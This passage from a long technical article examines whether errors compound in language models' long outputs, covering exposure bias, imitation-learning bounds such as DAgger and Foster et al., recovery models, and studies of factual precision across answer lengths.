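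### Weaker forms of the argument

The LessWrong essay also quotes a commenter called Razied, who defends LeCun. Razied argues that a model trained on human writing predicts well when the preceding text looks like human writing, but that once the model starts generating, part of that text is its own. In Razied's example, ChatGPT is playing chess and writes that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books do not contain that sort of mistake, so the model has no examples of how to continue. It treats the capture as real and drifts towards senseless moves. This mismatch between training and use is known as exposure bias.

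Razied thought that training on a large number of model mistakes, each followed by a correction, would solve the problem, but doubted that anyone could collect enough examples. The essay responds that a model only needs to learn to correct small deviations, which would stop mistakes as they appear. Nobody in the exchange could say how much data that would take.

After Gwern objected, Razied conceded that factual errors need not rise steadily and instead defended a claim about probability. Razied's argument treats human writing and the model's writing as two random processes. Under the human process, a typical model text of n tokens is about exp(−nτ) times as probable as a typical human text of the same length, where τ measures how much the two processes differ per token. If τ is 0.01, a typical model text of 1,000 tokens is about 22,000 times less probable than a typical human one. As the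 model writes more, its text gets further from anything in its training data.

The essay's author accepted the calculation but not Razied's conclusion. Multiplying n small differences together gives a tiny number for almost any two different processes. A careful historian who used unusually many semicolons would also produce texts that are very improbable under ordinary writing habits, even if every sentence were true. The relevant test is whether each next step makes sense given the text so far. Razied's calculation also requires τ to be positive, which isn't guaranteed when the software favours the most likely tokens and so makes the model's text more predictable than human text.

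Razied then repeated the chess test with GPT-4, against the chess program Stockfish. GPT-4 made 24 legal and mostly sensible moves. When Stockfish captured a rook on the next turn, GPT-4 suggested three replies, all illegal, because it had lost track of its king and rooks. By the end of the discussion, Razied no longer believed that language models were doomed, and suggested that different abilities break down at different lengths. Grammar might never break down, since the web is full of small slips followed by correct text. Scientific papers would be harder, because people seldom publish the process of catching their own errors. On this view, errors need not compound exponentially, and they are more likely to accumulate in kinds of writing where the training text seldom shows mistakes being corrected.

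In the interview, LeCun proposed an alternative system that would use an internal model of the world to search for a good answer in an abstract form, and only then put it into words. Sawtell-Rickson points out that a world model also predicts one state from another and is imperfect, so its errors can accumulate too.

### How far a small gain in accuracy goes

Even if the exponential holds exactly, it doesn't imply a fixed limit on length. Let p be the chance that a step is correct. A run of H steps has no errors with probability p^H. To find the length at which success falls to a chosen level s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides:

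H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or 69 steps. For p = 0.999, it is −0.693 divided by −0.0010005, or 693 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 11 | 34 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%, makes the 50% horizon about ten times as long. When the accuracy p is near 1, ln(p) is very close to −(1 − p), so the horizon is almost exactly inversely proportional to the error rate, which here falls to a tenth.

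Razied concluded pessimistically from the same relationship that halving the error rate, "a truly outstanding feat", only doubles the length of a coherent text. Whether that is discouraging depends on how fast error rates fall. A 50% chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake requires an error rate of about one in 14,400 steps. LeCun is right that no error rate above zero is low enough for outputs of unlimited length, but people need outputs of finite length.

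Such forecasts are also sensitive to small errors in measured accuracy. A researcher who measures per-step accuracy as 99.5% when it is really 99% will predict a 50% horizon of 138 steps, twice the true figure.

### A model with recovery

The simplest way to drop the assumption that errors are permanent is to let a run move between two states, right and wrong. At each step, a run that is right goes wrong with probability a, and a run that is wrong gets back with probability r. If w is the share of runs in the wrong state now, the share after one more step is

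w × (1 − r) + (1 − w) × a.

The first part counts wrong runs that stay wrong, and the second counts right runs that have just gone wrong. Over time the share settles where the two flows balance, with as many runs going wrong as getting back. That means (1 − w) × a = w × r, and solving for w gives

w = a / (a + r).

Starting from a correct state, the share of wrong runs after t steps is this long-run value multiplied by 1 − (1 − a − r)^t. With a fixed at 0.01, the recovery rate makes a very large difference:

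| Chance of recovery per step | Wrong after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 10% | 39% | 63% | 100% |
| r = 0.1 | 6.3% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| r = 0.2 | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The top row uses LeCun's formula. In the other two rows, a run that is on track is just as likely to go wrong at each step, but an error lasts ten steps on average when r is 0.1 and five when r is 0.2. In those two rows, the chance that a run is wrong barely rises after 50 steps.

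LeCun's slide cites a paper that already allows for recovery from errors. *Faith and Fate* (Nouha Dziri and colleagues, 2023) examines why language models fail at problems with many dependent steps. One of its results assumes that, at each step, a model goes wrong with probability ε and recovers from an error with probability at most c. The chance sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) × sₙ₋₁ + c. If c is zero, the bound shrinks to zero, as in LeCun's formula. If c is positive, the bound levels off at c/(ε + c), which is the two-state result in different notation. Dziri and colleagues had in mind recovery by luck, when a wrong input happens to produce a right output. A model that checks its work could have a much higher c.

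The table gives the chance of being right at a particular moment. The chance of never having been wrong after 100 steps is still 0.99^100, or 37%, in every row. Success in a calculation or a software repair usually depends on the final state, so recovery helps a great deal. In a written report, an earlier false sentence stays on the page and lowers the report's factual precision, even if a later correction helps readers who reach it. LeCun's formula therefore describes the chance of an error-free report better than it describes the chance of success for an agent that can go back and edit its work.

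Recovery has limits for agents too, because some mistakes are permanent. If a is 0.01, r is 0.2 and each step spent in the wrong state carries a 1% chance of irreversible failure, the chance of success again declines exponentially, but far more slowly. Half the runs are lost after about 1,500 steps, compared with 69 without recovery.

### Telling the two models apart

Miranda proposes a direct test using systems that combine a language model with a strict checker, such as Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The test would measure how often these systems succeed at different lengths, then compare how well the results fit LeCun's exponential, the two-state model, and a constant success rate that ignores length. If the two-state model fits best, Miranda argues, the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker, and there is less reason to abandon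 such models altogether. Miranda reports no results in the post.

The test would need long tasks, because the two models can give nearly the same success rate on short ones. With a = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the two-state model gives 92% success at 20 steps, and so does a plain exponential with an error rate of 0.43% per step. At 100 steps, the two-state model gives 91% and the exponential 65%. A curve that levels off would still not prove recovery, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also flatten it.

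Researchers could get stronger evidence by labelling every state in a run as right or wrong. They could then estimate a from how often a wrong state follows a right one, and r from how often a right state follows a wrong one. They would have to label the state of the work, not just the latest action. In the software-engineering runs described earlier, a correct step followed most wrong ones, but an agent can take a correct step without repairing the damage from the wrong one.

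Researchers could test recovery more directly by copying a run partway through, inserting a mistake into one copy, and continuing each copy many times. If errors are permanent, the altered copies never recover. Under the two-state model with a = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the gap between the two groups in the share of runs in the error state halves about every six steps. The same experiment could show whether r stays constant or whether an error becomes harder to undo once later work depends on it.

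## Exposure bias: training on correct text, generating from one's own

The formulas above take the chances of error and recovery as given. Exposure bias, the mismatch between training and use in Razied's chess example, is the oldest explanation of why one error might make another more likely.

### Two kinds of context

In basic training, a model predicts each token of a human-written passage from the tokens before it. Suppose the passage reads "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and after "born in" the model gives Paris a probability of 30% and Warsaw 20%. The training software computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability, which here is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. It adjusts the model to lower that penalty. The model then predicts the next token from the text with "Warsaw" in it, even though it gave Paris a higher probability. Engineers call this use of the correct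 text teacher forcing.

When the model generates text, wrong words are not replaced with the correct ones. If the software wrongly picks "Paris", the model has to continue from a sentence unlike those it trained on. Its next prediction may then be worse, which would make the context even less like its training text.

### From a small error rate to a quadratic cost

Robotics researchers encountered this problem before language model researchers did. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, such as a driver. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains it to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Next-token training is behaviour cloning with tokens as actions and the text so far as the situation. A program that drifts towards the edge of the road encounters views that a good driver's recordings never contain. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed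 in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting error can grow with the square of the task's length.

The derivation is short. Let a task have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the learner's average error rate in the situations the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the learner is on the expert's path, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ, the error rate at that step on that path. The recordings give no information about what the learner does afterwards. In the worst case, it pays the full cost at step t and at every later one, T − t + 1 steps in all. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

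ε₁ × T + ε₂ × (T − 1) + … + ε_T × 1 ≤ T × (ε₁ + … + ε_T) = εT².

If each mistake affected just the step where it occurred, the total would be only εT. The table compares the two cases for an error rate of 0.1%.

| Steps | Expected wrong steps if mistakes have no after-effects | If the first mistake spoils every later step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

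The right-hand column nearly quadruples from 100 to 200 steps. Growth slows later because wrong steps can't outnumber total steps. Unlike LeCun's formula, this calculation measures how much of the run is wrong.

Some tasks do behave this badly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example whose formula also fits a simple task, tracking whether a running count is odd or even. One slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip cancels it. A learner that slips on 0.1% of steps gives an average of 4.7 wrong answers over 100 steps, instead of the 0.1 it would give if slips didn't affect later answers. The proof doesn't show how common such tasks are.

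### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). An expert first demonstrates the task, and a learner trains on the recordings. The learner then performs the task, and the expert gives the correct action for every situation the learner reaches, including those that only its mistakes could have produced. These examples are added to the dataset, a new learner trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats.

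To see why this helps, start with a run that the expert controls throughout and hand it to the learner one step at a time. Let ε now be the error rate in the learner's own situations. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Each handover adds at most u × ε on average, so T handovers add at most

uTε.

If the expert can correct any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. An irreversible mistake can make u as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. DAgger's guarantee also requires roughly uT rounds of training, a bounded and strongly convex loss function, and a type of learner that can achieve a low error rate across all the situations collected.

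In one experiment, a program steered in the racing game *Super Tux Kart* using a small image of the screen. More laps of human driving did not help the ordinary behaviour-cloning program, because the laps were nearly alike and never showed how to get back from the edge of the track. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned program often got stuck against obstacles because its expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings contained no examples of getting free.

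The gain was smaller for recognizing handwritten words letter by letter, a task closer to writing. A program that read each letter separately got 82% right. Using the previous letter as a clue raised accuracy to 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and to 85.5% with DAgger.

### Scheduled sampling and rewards for whole texts

DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in any situation. For text, that would mean a person supplying the best next word for millions of partial texts written by the model. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues proposed a less laborious method in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). As *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes it, the model draws its own next token at each position. With probability p, that token goes into the context for later predictions; otherwise, the correct token does.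 Training begins with mostly correct tokens and gradually shifts towards the model's own. Bengio and colleagues reported significant gains on several tasks and used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 image-captioning contest.

The method changes the context but keeps the original text as the target. Suppose the passage reads "Curie was born in Warsaw" and the model's own token replaces "born" with "from". The next target is still "in", so the model learns to write "Curie was from in". In DAgger, an expert would have provided a new target to fit the changed context.

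Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring whole outputs that the model writes itself, so the model trains on its own text, as it does in use. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) had a model write complete summaries, translations and captions, scored them by their overlap with a human-written reference, and made high-scoring outputs more likely. A model that starts out writing nonsense would almost never earn a useful score, so their method, MIXER, began with ordinary training. For summaries, this lasted 20 passes through the data. Reinforcement learning was then applied to the last two words of each output, and to two more words every five passes.

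### Do models recover from distorted beginnings?

Researchers proposed these remedies on the assumption that exposure bias was serious. He, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 words of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more words taken either from the real article or from the model's own output. The model then wrote another 20 words. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have written much better after real text, and the advantage should have grown as the added text got longer.

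On automatic measures of quality and diversity, real beginnings improved the result by less than 1%. The gain on one diversity measure rose from 0.2% to 0.8% as the beginnings grew longer, while the gains on the other measures stayed flat. Human raters also saw little difference. With 60-word beginnings, they rated the continuations' quality 3.61 out of 5 when the beginning was real and 3.59 when the model had written it. Ratings of how well the continuation fitted its context differed more, 3.93 against 3.80, but that gap was about the same with 20-word beginnings.

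He et al. also shuffled the words in the beginnings. This lowered quality scores by 6% after 20 shuffled words and 10% after 60, but the drop in quality shrank as the model wrote further past the shuffled words. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it keeps ordinary errors from accumulating.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, using longer texts. They gave the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, 20,000 openings of 50 tokens each and had it continue them up to a total length of 512 tokens. A GPT-2 model with extra training on Wikipedia stood in for the correct answer. They measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token, both on real text and on text the small model had written. On the small model's own text, the total difference grew almost quadratically with length. If errors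 did not accumulate, it would have grown linearly, at the rate measured on real text.

The size of the effect depended on how the software picked tokens:

| Method of picking tokens | Error beyond the no-accumulation level |
|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 61% |
| Beam search, which compares several candidate texts | 70% |
| Random, following the model's probabilities | 39% |
| Random, with the probabilities evened out somewhat | 25% |

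"Almost quadratically" describes the shape of the curve and can make the increase in error sound larger than it was. If the figures apply at the full 512 tokens, the total error for the most-likely-token method was 1.6 times the level without accumulation, whereas the classical upper bound would allow 512 times. If the excess grew steadily, the error rate at the end of the text would be about 2.2 times the rate on real text.

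The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. He and colleagues picked tokens at random and mostly stopped at 60 words. Steady growth to a total excess of 39% at 512 tokens implies only about 5% at 60, which their measures could easily have missed. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures.

Arora and colleagues' reference model is also a weakness because it is another GPT-2 trained on correct text, so its predictions may be poor on the same strange passages. Many of those passages repeated themselves. When the software always picked the most likely token, one continuation repeated the sentence "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans" until it reached the length limit. A larger excess generally went with more repetition, so the accumulation may partly reflect a tendency to loop.

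Neither study checked facts. The evened-out random method had the smallest excess error in Arora and colleagues' tests, yet its sample text placed Fort Hood, a Texas army base, near "Fort Laramie, Mississippi". The model tested by He and colleagues wrote that Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, flew Japanese Zero fighters after the war. A model can recover its fluency after a mistake and still get facts wrong. Standard test scores would not reveal accumulation either, because they measure predictions on human text. Arora and colleagues found that the usual score, perplexity, correlated almost perfectly with the error rate on real text (0.9997) but much less with the error on the model's own text (0.40).

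Tests from 2026 still find exposure bias in some specialised models, though they don't cover the leading chatbots. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) examined a small model for images and text that had learned to imitate a larger one. On 1,000 examples with answers of more than 100 tokens, the accumulated difference between the two models was larger on the small model's own text than on correct text, and the gap widened with length. *MemDLM* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked answer and fills in the words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. As it filled in the text, its errors on its own half-finished answers rose steeply relative to its errors on correct ones, though a modified training method reduced the rise. Giving up autoregressive generation, as LeCun recommends, therefore doesn't remove exposure bias by itself.

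### When length stops mattering

The classical bound uses only the average error rate, so it doesn't distinguish mistakes scattered across many runs from mistakes concentrated in a few. Suppose a learner makes a mistake at 0.1% of the steps on the expert's path, in tasks of 100 steps. If the mistakes are scattered, about one run in ten contains one. If each such run loses all 100 steps, the average loss is about 10 steps per run, or εT². If the mistakes are packed into as few runs as possible, only one run in 1,000 contains any, and the average loss is at most 0.1 steps per run, or εT.

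Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure error by the share of runs in which the learner departs from the expert at any point. This share is the same whether one follows the expert's run or the learner's, because the two are identical until the first disagreement. A learner that rarely departs from the expert on the expert's recorded runs will therefore rarely do so on its own. Next-token training controls this share because the penalties for all the tokens in a text add up to the negative logarithm of the whole text's probability, so training in effect fits whole texts.

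Their main theorem has four assumptions:

- The expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation.
- The set of models that training can choose from, Π, includes one that behaves exactly like the expert. This is called realisability.
- The total score for a run lies between 0 and R, however long the run is.
- The size of Π does not grow with length. This is plausible when a model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do.

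If training minimises the logarithmic penalty on n expert runs, then with probability 1 − δ the learner's average score falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The bound does not include the length of the task. With a million candidate models, R = 1 and δ = 5%, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 1%, whether each has ten steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a point, R equals the number of steps, T, and the shortfall can grow at most linearly with length.

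People do not write deterministically, since a sentence can continue in many good ways. Foster and colleagues prove a weaker result for nondeterministic experts. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, n, so halving it can take four times as many examples. The shortfall still doesn't depend on length when the total score has a fixed range. But if every step earns points, the number of examples needed can grow with the square of the length, T², in the worst case, even when the learner can consult the expert during training.

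Nor does matching the expert guarantee accuracy. A model that imitates careless writers perfectly will make factual errors as often as they do.

Foster and colleagues also tested the theory, giving each learner the same design as its expert so that perfect imitation was possible. For a simulated walking figure and the video game *Beamrider*, they varied the length of runs from 50 to 500 steps and scored whole runs on a fixed scale. As runs got longer, the gap between learner and expert stayed about the same or shrank slightly. In their only language task, a small GPT-2-style model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. With the same number of examples, it did worse as the series grew longer. They attribute this to the task itself becoming harder, and their measure of the expert's complexity did rise with length. Long factual answers may resemble the bracket task more than the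 walking figure, because a longer answer usually requires more knowledge.

### When no available model is good enough

Realisability is a strong assumption for human writing, because authors draw on memories, conversations and documents that the model never sees. It can also fail when a small model lacks the capacity to imitate a large one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this problem, known as misspecification, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Under misspecification, even the best available model differs from the source of the text.

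Rohatgi and colleagues measure the difference between a model and the source of its training text with the squared Hellinger distance over whole texts. This distance is 0 when the two produce every text with the same probability and 2 when they never produce the same text. If the best available model is at distance d, training would ideally find a model at a distance close to d, whatever the length of the text. They prove that next-token training can instead produce a model whose distance grows in proportion to length, up to a constant limit, even with unlimited data.

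Suppose model A imitates its source perfectly except on one text in 10,000, where it gets a penalty of 5 on each of 1,000 tokens. Its average penalty is 0.5 per text. Model B is very slightly wrong everywhere, with a penalty of 0.0004 per token, or 0.4 per text. B does better on the training objective because its average penalty is lower. But A almost always writes exactly as the source would, while B's small deviations add up over 1,000 tokens and noticeably change what it writes.

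If no available model ever makes a token more than W times less likely than the source does, the final distance is at most about T × ln(W) × d/δ, plus a term that vanishes as the data grows. Here δ is the allowed chance of failure. A different training method avoids the dependence on length, but it has to compare candidate models on whole texts, which is impractical for large models.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any training method that adds up a separate penalty for each token can suffer damage proportional to length. Their proof uses models that, unlike real language models, have separate parameters for each position, and a case where the best model's distance is only 2^(−T). For simplified models that do share parameters, they show that no fast algorithm can do far better, assuming a standard problem in cryptography is hard. These are worst-case results, and they acknowledge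 that their notion of misspecification may not suit the training of real language models.

Misspecification may also explain why DAgger helped so much in the racing game. The steering program was a simple linear formula applied to a small image, and it probably couldn't reproduce a human driver's choices however many laps it was trained on. DAgger made it accurate in the situations its own driving led to.

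### Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs

Most of this evidence and theory concerns models that learned by imitation. Developers now usually follow next-token training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers or carries out tasks and learns from a score. The model then trains on contexts that include its own mistakes, as in DAgger. This may help explain why reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, seem less affected by their own past errors.

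Training matches use only for the kinds of task that the model practised. A score for the whole output is also less informative than the corrections DAgger's expert gives at every step, because it doesn't show which step went wrong. If a mathematics problem is scored only on its final answer, training rewards noticing and repairing a slip, but doesn't penalize a false remark that leaves the answer unchanged. A long report has no single final answer, so training discourages its false claims only if the scoring method checks them.

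## Why factual precision falls as answers get longer

Exposure bias would make late claims less accurate because the model builds on its own mistakes. A simpler possible explanation is facts exhaustion, where the model gives the facts it knows best first and has only less certain ones left for later. Zhao and colleagues, who designed the scoring method BAFE, tested these explanations most directly.

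### Late errors and long answers

Min and colleagues reported in 2023 that the later parts of machine-written biographies had markedly lower precision for all three systems they tested. They suggested that facts stated early, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in training text, and that early errors may lead to later ones. Their data could not separate these two explanations.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied models that describe pictures. Objects that were not in the picture appeared mostly near the end of the description, and this was as true of short descriptions as of long ones. They concluded that asking for shorter descriptions would not remove the problem. This doesn't contradict Min and colleagues, although Zhao and colleagues cite it as evidence against an effect of length,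 because errors can cluster at the end of every answer, whatever its length. To find out whether longer answers have a higher error rate, researchers have to vary the length and keep the subjects the same.

### The same subjects at five lengths

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of the 183 people from Min and colleagues' study and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. The precision of the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

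The share of unsupported claims in the biographies thus rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains 8.6 times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one. It would contain five times as many if the share had stayed constant.

These figures are averages over whole biographies, so they understate how much less reliable the added text is. Suppose that each longer biography repeats the shorter one and then adds to it. The precision of the added part follows by subtraction:

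| Part of the biography | Precision of a biography that ends here | Implied precision of this part |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 words | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Words 101 to 200 | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| Words 201 to 500 | 90.5% | 89.4% |

On this estimate, nearly all of the decline in precision comes between the first hundred words and the second hundred. The estimate is rough because GPT-4o wrote each biography from scratch, but Zhao and colleagues also found a similar pattern when they measured precision by sentence. The first sentence of a biography had a precision of 97.1% and the second 92.0%, while everything after the first averaged 90.8%.

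### Testing for error propagation

If errors cause further errors, unsupported claims should come in runs. Zhao and colleagues turned each biography into a series of zeros, for supported claims, and ones, for unsupported claims. They then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value x matches the value k places later:

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the share of unsupported claims in the biography. For neighbouring claims (k = 1), the result was about 0.1, and for claims further apart it was close to zero. GPT-3.5-Turbo also scored about 0.1, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.18.

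At an overall error rate of 9.5%, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim is about twice as likely to be unsupported if the previous one was (about 19% versus 9%). Some of that gap probably arises without propagation, since neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence and concern the same obscure event. Even if propagation caused the whole gap, it would raise the error rate by only about one point, from 8.6% to 9.5%. That rise would occur within the first few claims, so it could not explain why a 500-word biography is less accurate than a 200-word one.

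The near-zero results for distant claims are weaker evidence. If the error rate rose steadily from 5% to 10% over a biography, the correlation would be only about 0.003, too small for this test to detect.

In the second test, Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of each biography false. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. GPT-4o then continued the biography from either the original sentence or the false one.

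| Part scored | Original first sentence | False first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.79% | 91.17% |

Factual precision in the continuations was slightly higher after a false sentence, though the difference is small enough to be chance. These continuations also contained slightly fewer claims, an average of 58.6 compared with 60.4, because GPT-4o left out some details.

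This is good evidence that a small, isolated mistake does little harm. It is weaker evidence about other mistakes, because hardly anything else in a biography of Ford depends on whether he was born in 1942 or 1943. A false profession, or confusion with someone who has the same name, would affect many later claims. BAFE would also miss part of the damage, because it counts true statements about the wrong person or film as correct.

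### Testing for an effect of long context

A model might also lose accuracy because it has more text to process. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life in 100 to 500 words, and the second, the only one they scored, covered the person's career in 200 words. The career section's precision stayed at about 92.5% as the first section got longer. It fell from 92.50% after 100 words to 92.26% after about 400 when the first section covered early life, and rose from 92.49% to 92.79% when it covered personal life.

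A few hundred words of context therefore make no noticeable difference. But 500 words is only about 650 tokens, and many tasks involve far more. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured how often 35 models made up answers to trap questions with 32,000 tokens of context, and tested most of them with longer contexts too. For most models, the rate rose as the context grew, although a few improved. The comparison is indirect because these contexts were supplied documents, not the model's own writing. Even so, Zhao and colleagues' result can't be extended to book-length reports or long agent runs.

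### Testing for facts exhaustion

That leaves facts exhaustion, which Zhao and colleagues tested by keeping responses at about 400 words and changing how many topics they covered. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on a single topic, such as early life, or 200 words on each of two topics. The researchers pooled the responses so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts.

Covering two topics instead of one raised precision from 86.02% to 88.27% for early life and career, and from 82.49% to 85.35% for early life and personal life. The responses were equally long, so total length can't explain the gain. Facts exhaustion can explain it, because the second 200 words on somebody's childhood require more obscure facts than the first 200.

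Two other explanations would also fit. Errors might spread within a topic but not across topics, so that changing the subject stops them. Or BAFE might reject more true claims about obscure topics. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly observe which facts GPT-4o had stored.

One of their examples also fits the explanation poorly. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrongly gave 2009 as the year he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court. Its 100-word version dated his term from February 2010, so the model had not run out of dates for this event.

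Such inconsistencies are common in small models. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) put 3,000 factual questions to 16 open models, both one at a time and in groups of five. Almost all the models did better with one question at a time. Within a group, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. The models could not choose which facts to give, so a habit of starting with the best-known ones does not explain this decline. The order of the questions might, because another model wrote them from a Wikipedia article and may have begun with the better-known facts. Errors also tended to follow errors, contrary to what Zhao and colleagues found over longer distances.

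Summaries offer a further test because their claims can be checked against the source document. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise documents of up to 8,000 tokens and scored how well the source supported each fifth of the summary. For the longest documents, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B showed no consistent decline and often scored lowest at the start.

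Yang and colleagues link the difference to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text. In most of the models, but not in Mistral, attention shifted towards the summary itself as it grew. This is a correlation across a handful of models. Their score may also underrate endings, because it compares each claim with one part of the source at a time, and a closing sentence often combines several parts. Still, summarising the document in pieces and merging the results cut the shortfall in the last fifth from 10.3 points to 2.0, which would be hard to explain if the model were just running out of facts.

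Facts exhaustion is therefore the best-supported explanation for GPT-4o's biographies, but other causes can produce the same decline in other tasks.

### Why uncommon facts are more often wrong

Facts exhaustion matters only if a model is less reliable on some facts than on others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why we should expect this. A model can apply patterns, such as those in spelling, to new cases, but birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has to have seen each one. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates.

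The argument uses an idea from Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 recorded sightings are of species that appear only once in the list, the chance that the next sighting will be of a species not yet on the list is about 20%. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the text probably omits many other birthdays that people ask about, and a model that answers questions about those birthdays has to guess.

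Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the error rate. Let s be the singleton rate, the share of N training examples whose question appears only once with an answer. Let m be the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities are from the real frequencies. Take birthdays, with m = 364, a singleton rate of 20% and a billion training examples. The two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each, so the error rate is at least 19%, minus δ. Basic next-token training tends to make δ small.

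The limit applies to models straight after pretraining, and only if they guess when unsure. A model that said "I don't know" whenever it was unsure would avoid these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training discourages this answer because most benchmarks reward guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

Models tend to make more factual errors about obscure subjects. In the biographies Min and colleagues tested, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. PerplexityAI's precision also fell by half, even though it searches the web. In programming, Fan and colleagues found the fewest invented packages and functions in Python, a very widely used language.

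A length requirement also rewards guessing, although Kalai and colleagues do not discuss answer length. A model told to write 500 words when it has solid facts for only 200 has to guess, pad or disobey. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar effect when models rewrote doctors' messages to patients in a more empathetic tone. Rewrites of the shortest messages contained 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts as the originals. Mistral's precision was 0.65 on these short messages and 0.88 on long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also added facts, but its precision stayed between 0.90 and 0.95, so padding does not have to be inaccurate.

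### What shorter answers lose

Asking for a shorter answer reduces the number of unsupported claims, but it also removes supported ones. Suppose a biography makes 12 claims per 100 words. At Zhao and colleagues' rates, a 100-word biography contains about 11 supported claims and one unsupported claim, and a 500-word biography contains about 54 supported and six unsupported. The extra 400 words add about 43 supported claims and five unsupported ones.

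Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a false claim does. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target, t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. By the estimate above, the average claim after the first 100 words of a biography is about 89.5% likely to be supported. With a target of 75%, where an error costs three points, the extra text is clearly worth having. With a target of 90%, where an error costs nine, the reader is slightly better off without it.

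Removing only a model's unreliable claims could work better than cutting everything after a certain point. *Only Say What You Know* trains models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base the answer on the reliable steps. In 1,000 answers prepared for this training, removing unreliable content raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The training raised Qwen3-8B's combined score for precision and recall from 65.6 to 70.6. Training the same model instead to decline questions it would probably get wrong lowered the score to 30.2, because refusing a whole answer also discards its correct claims.

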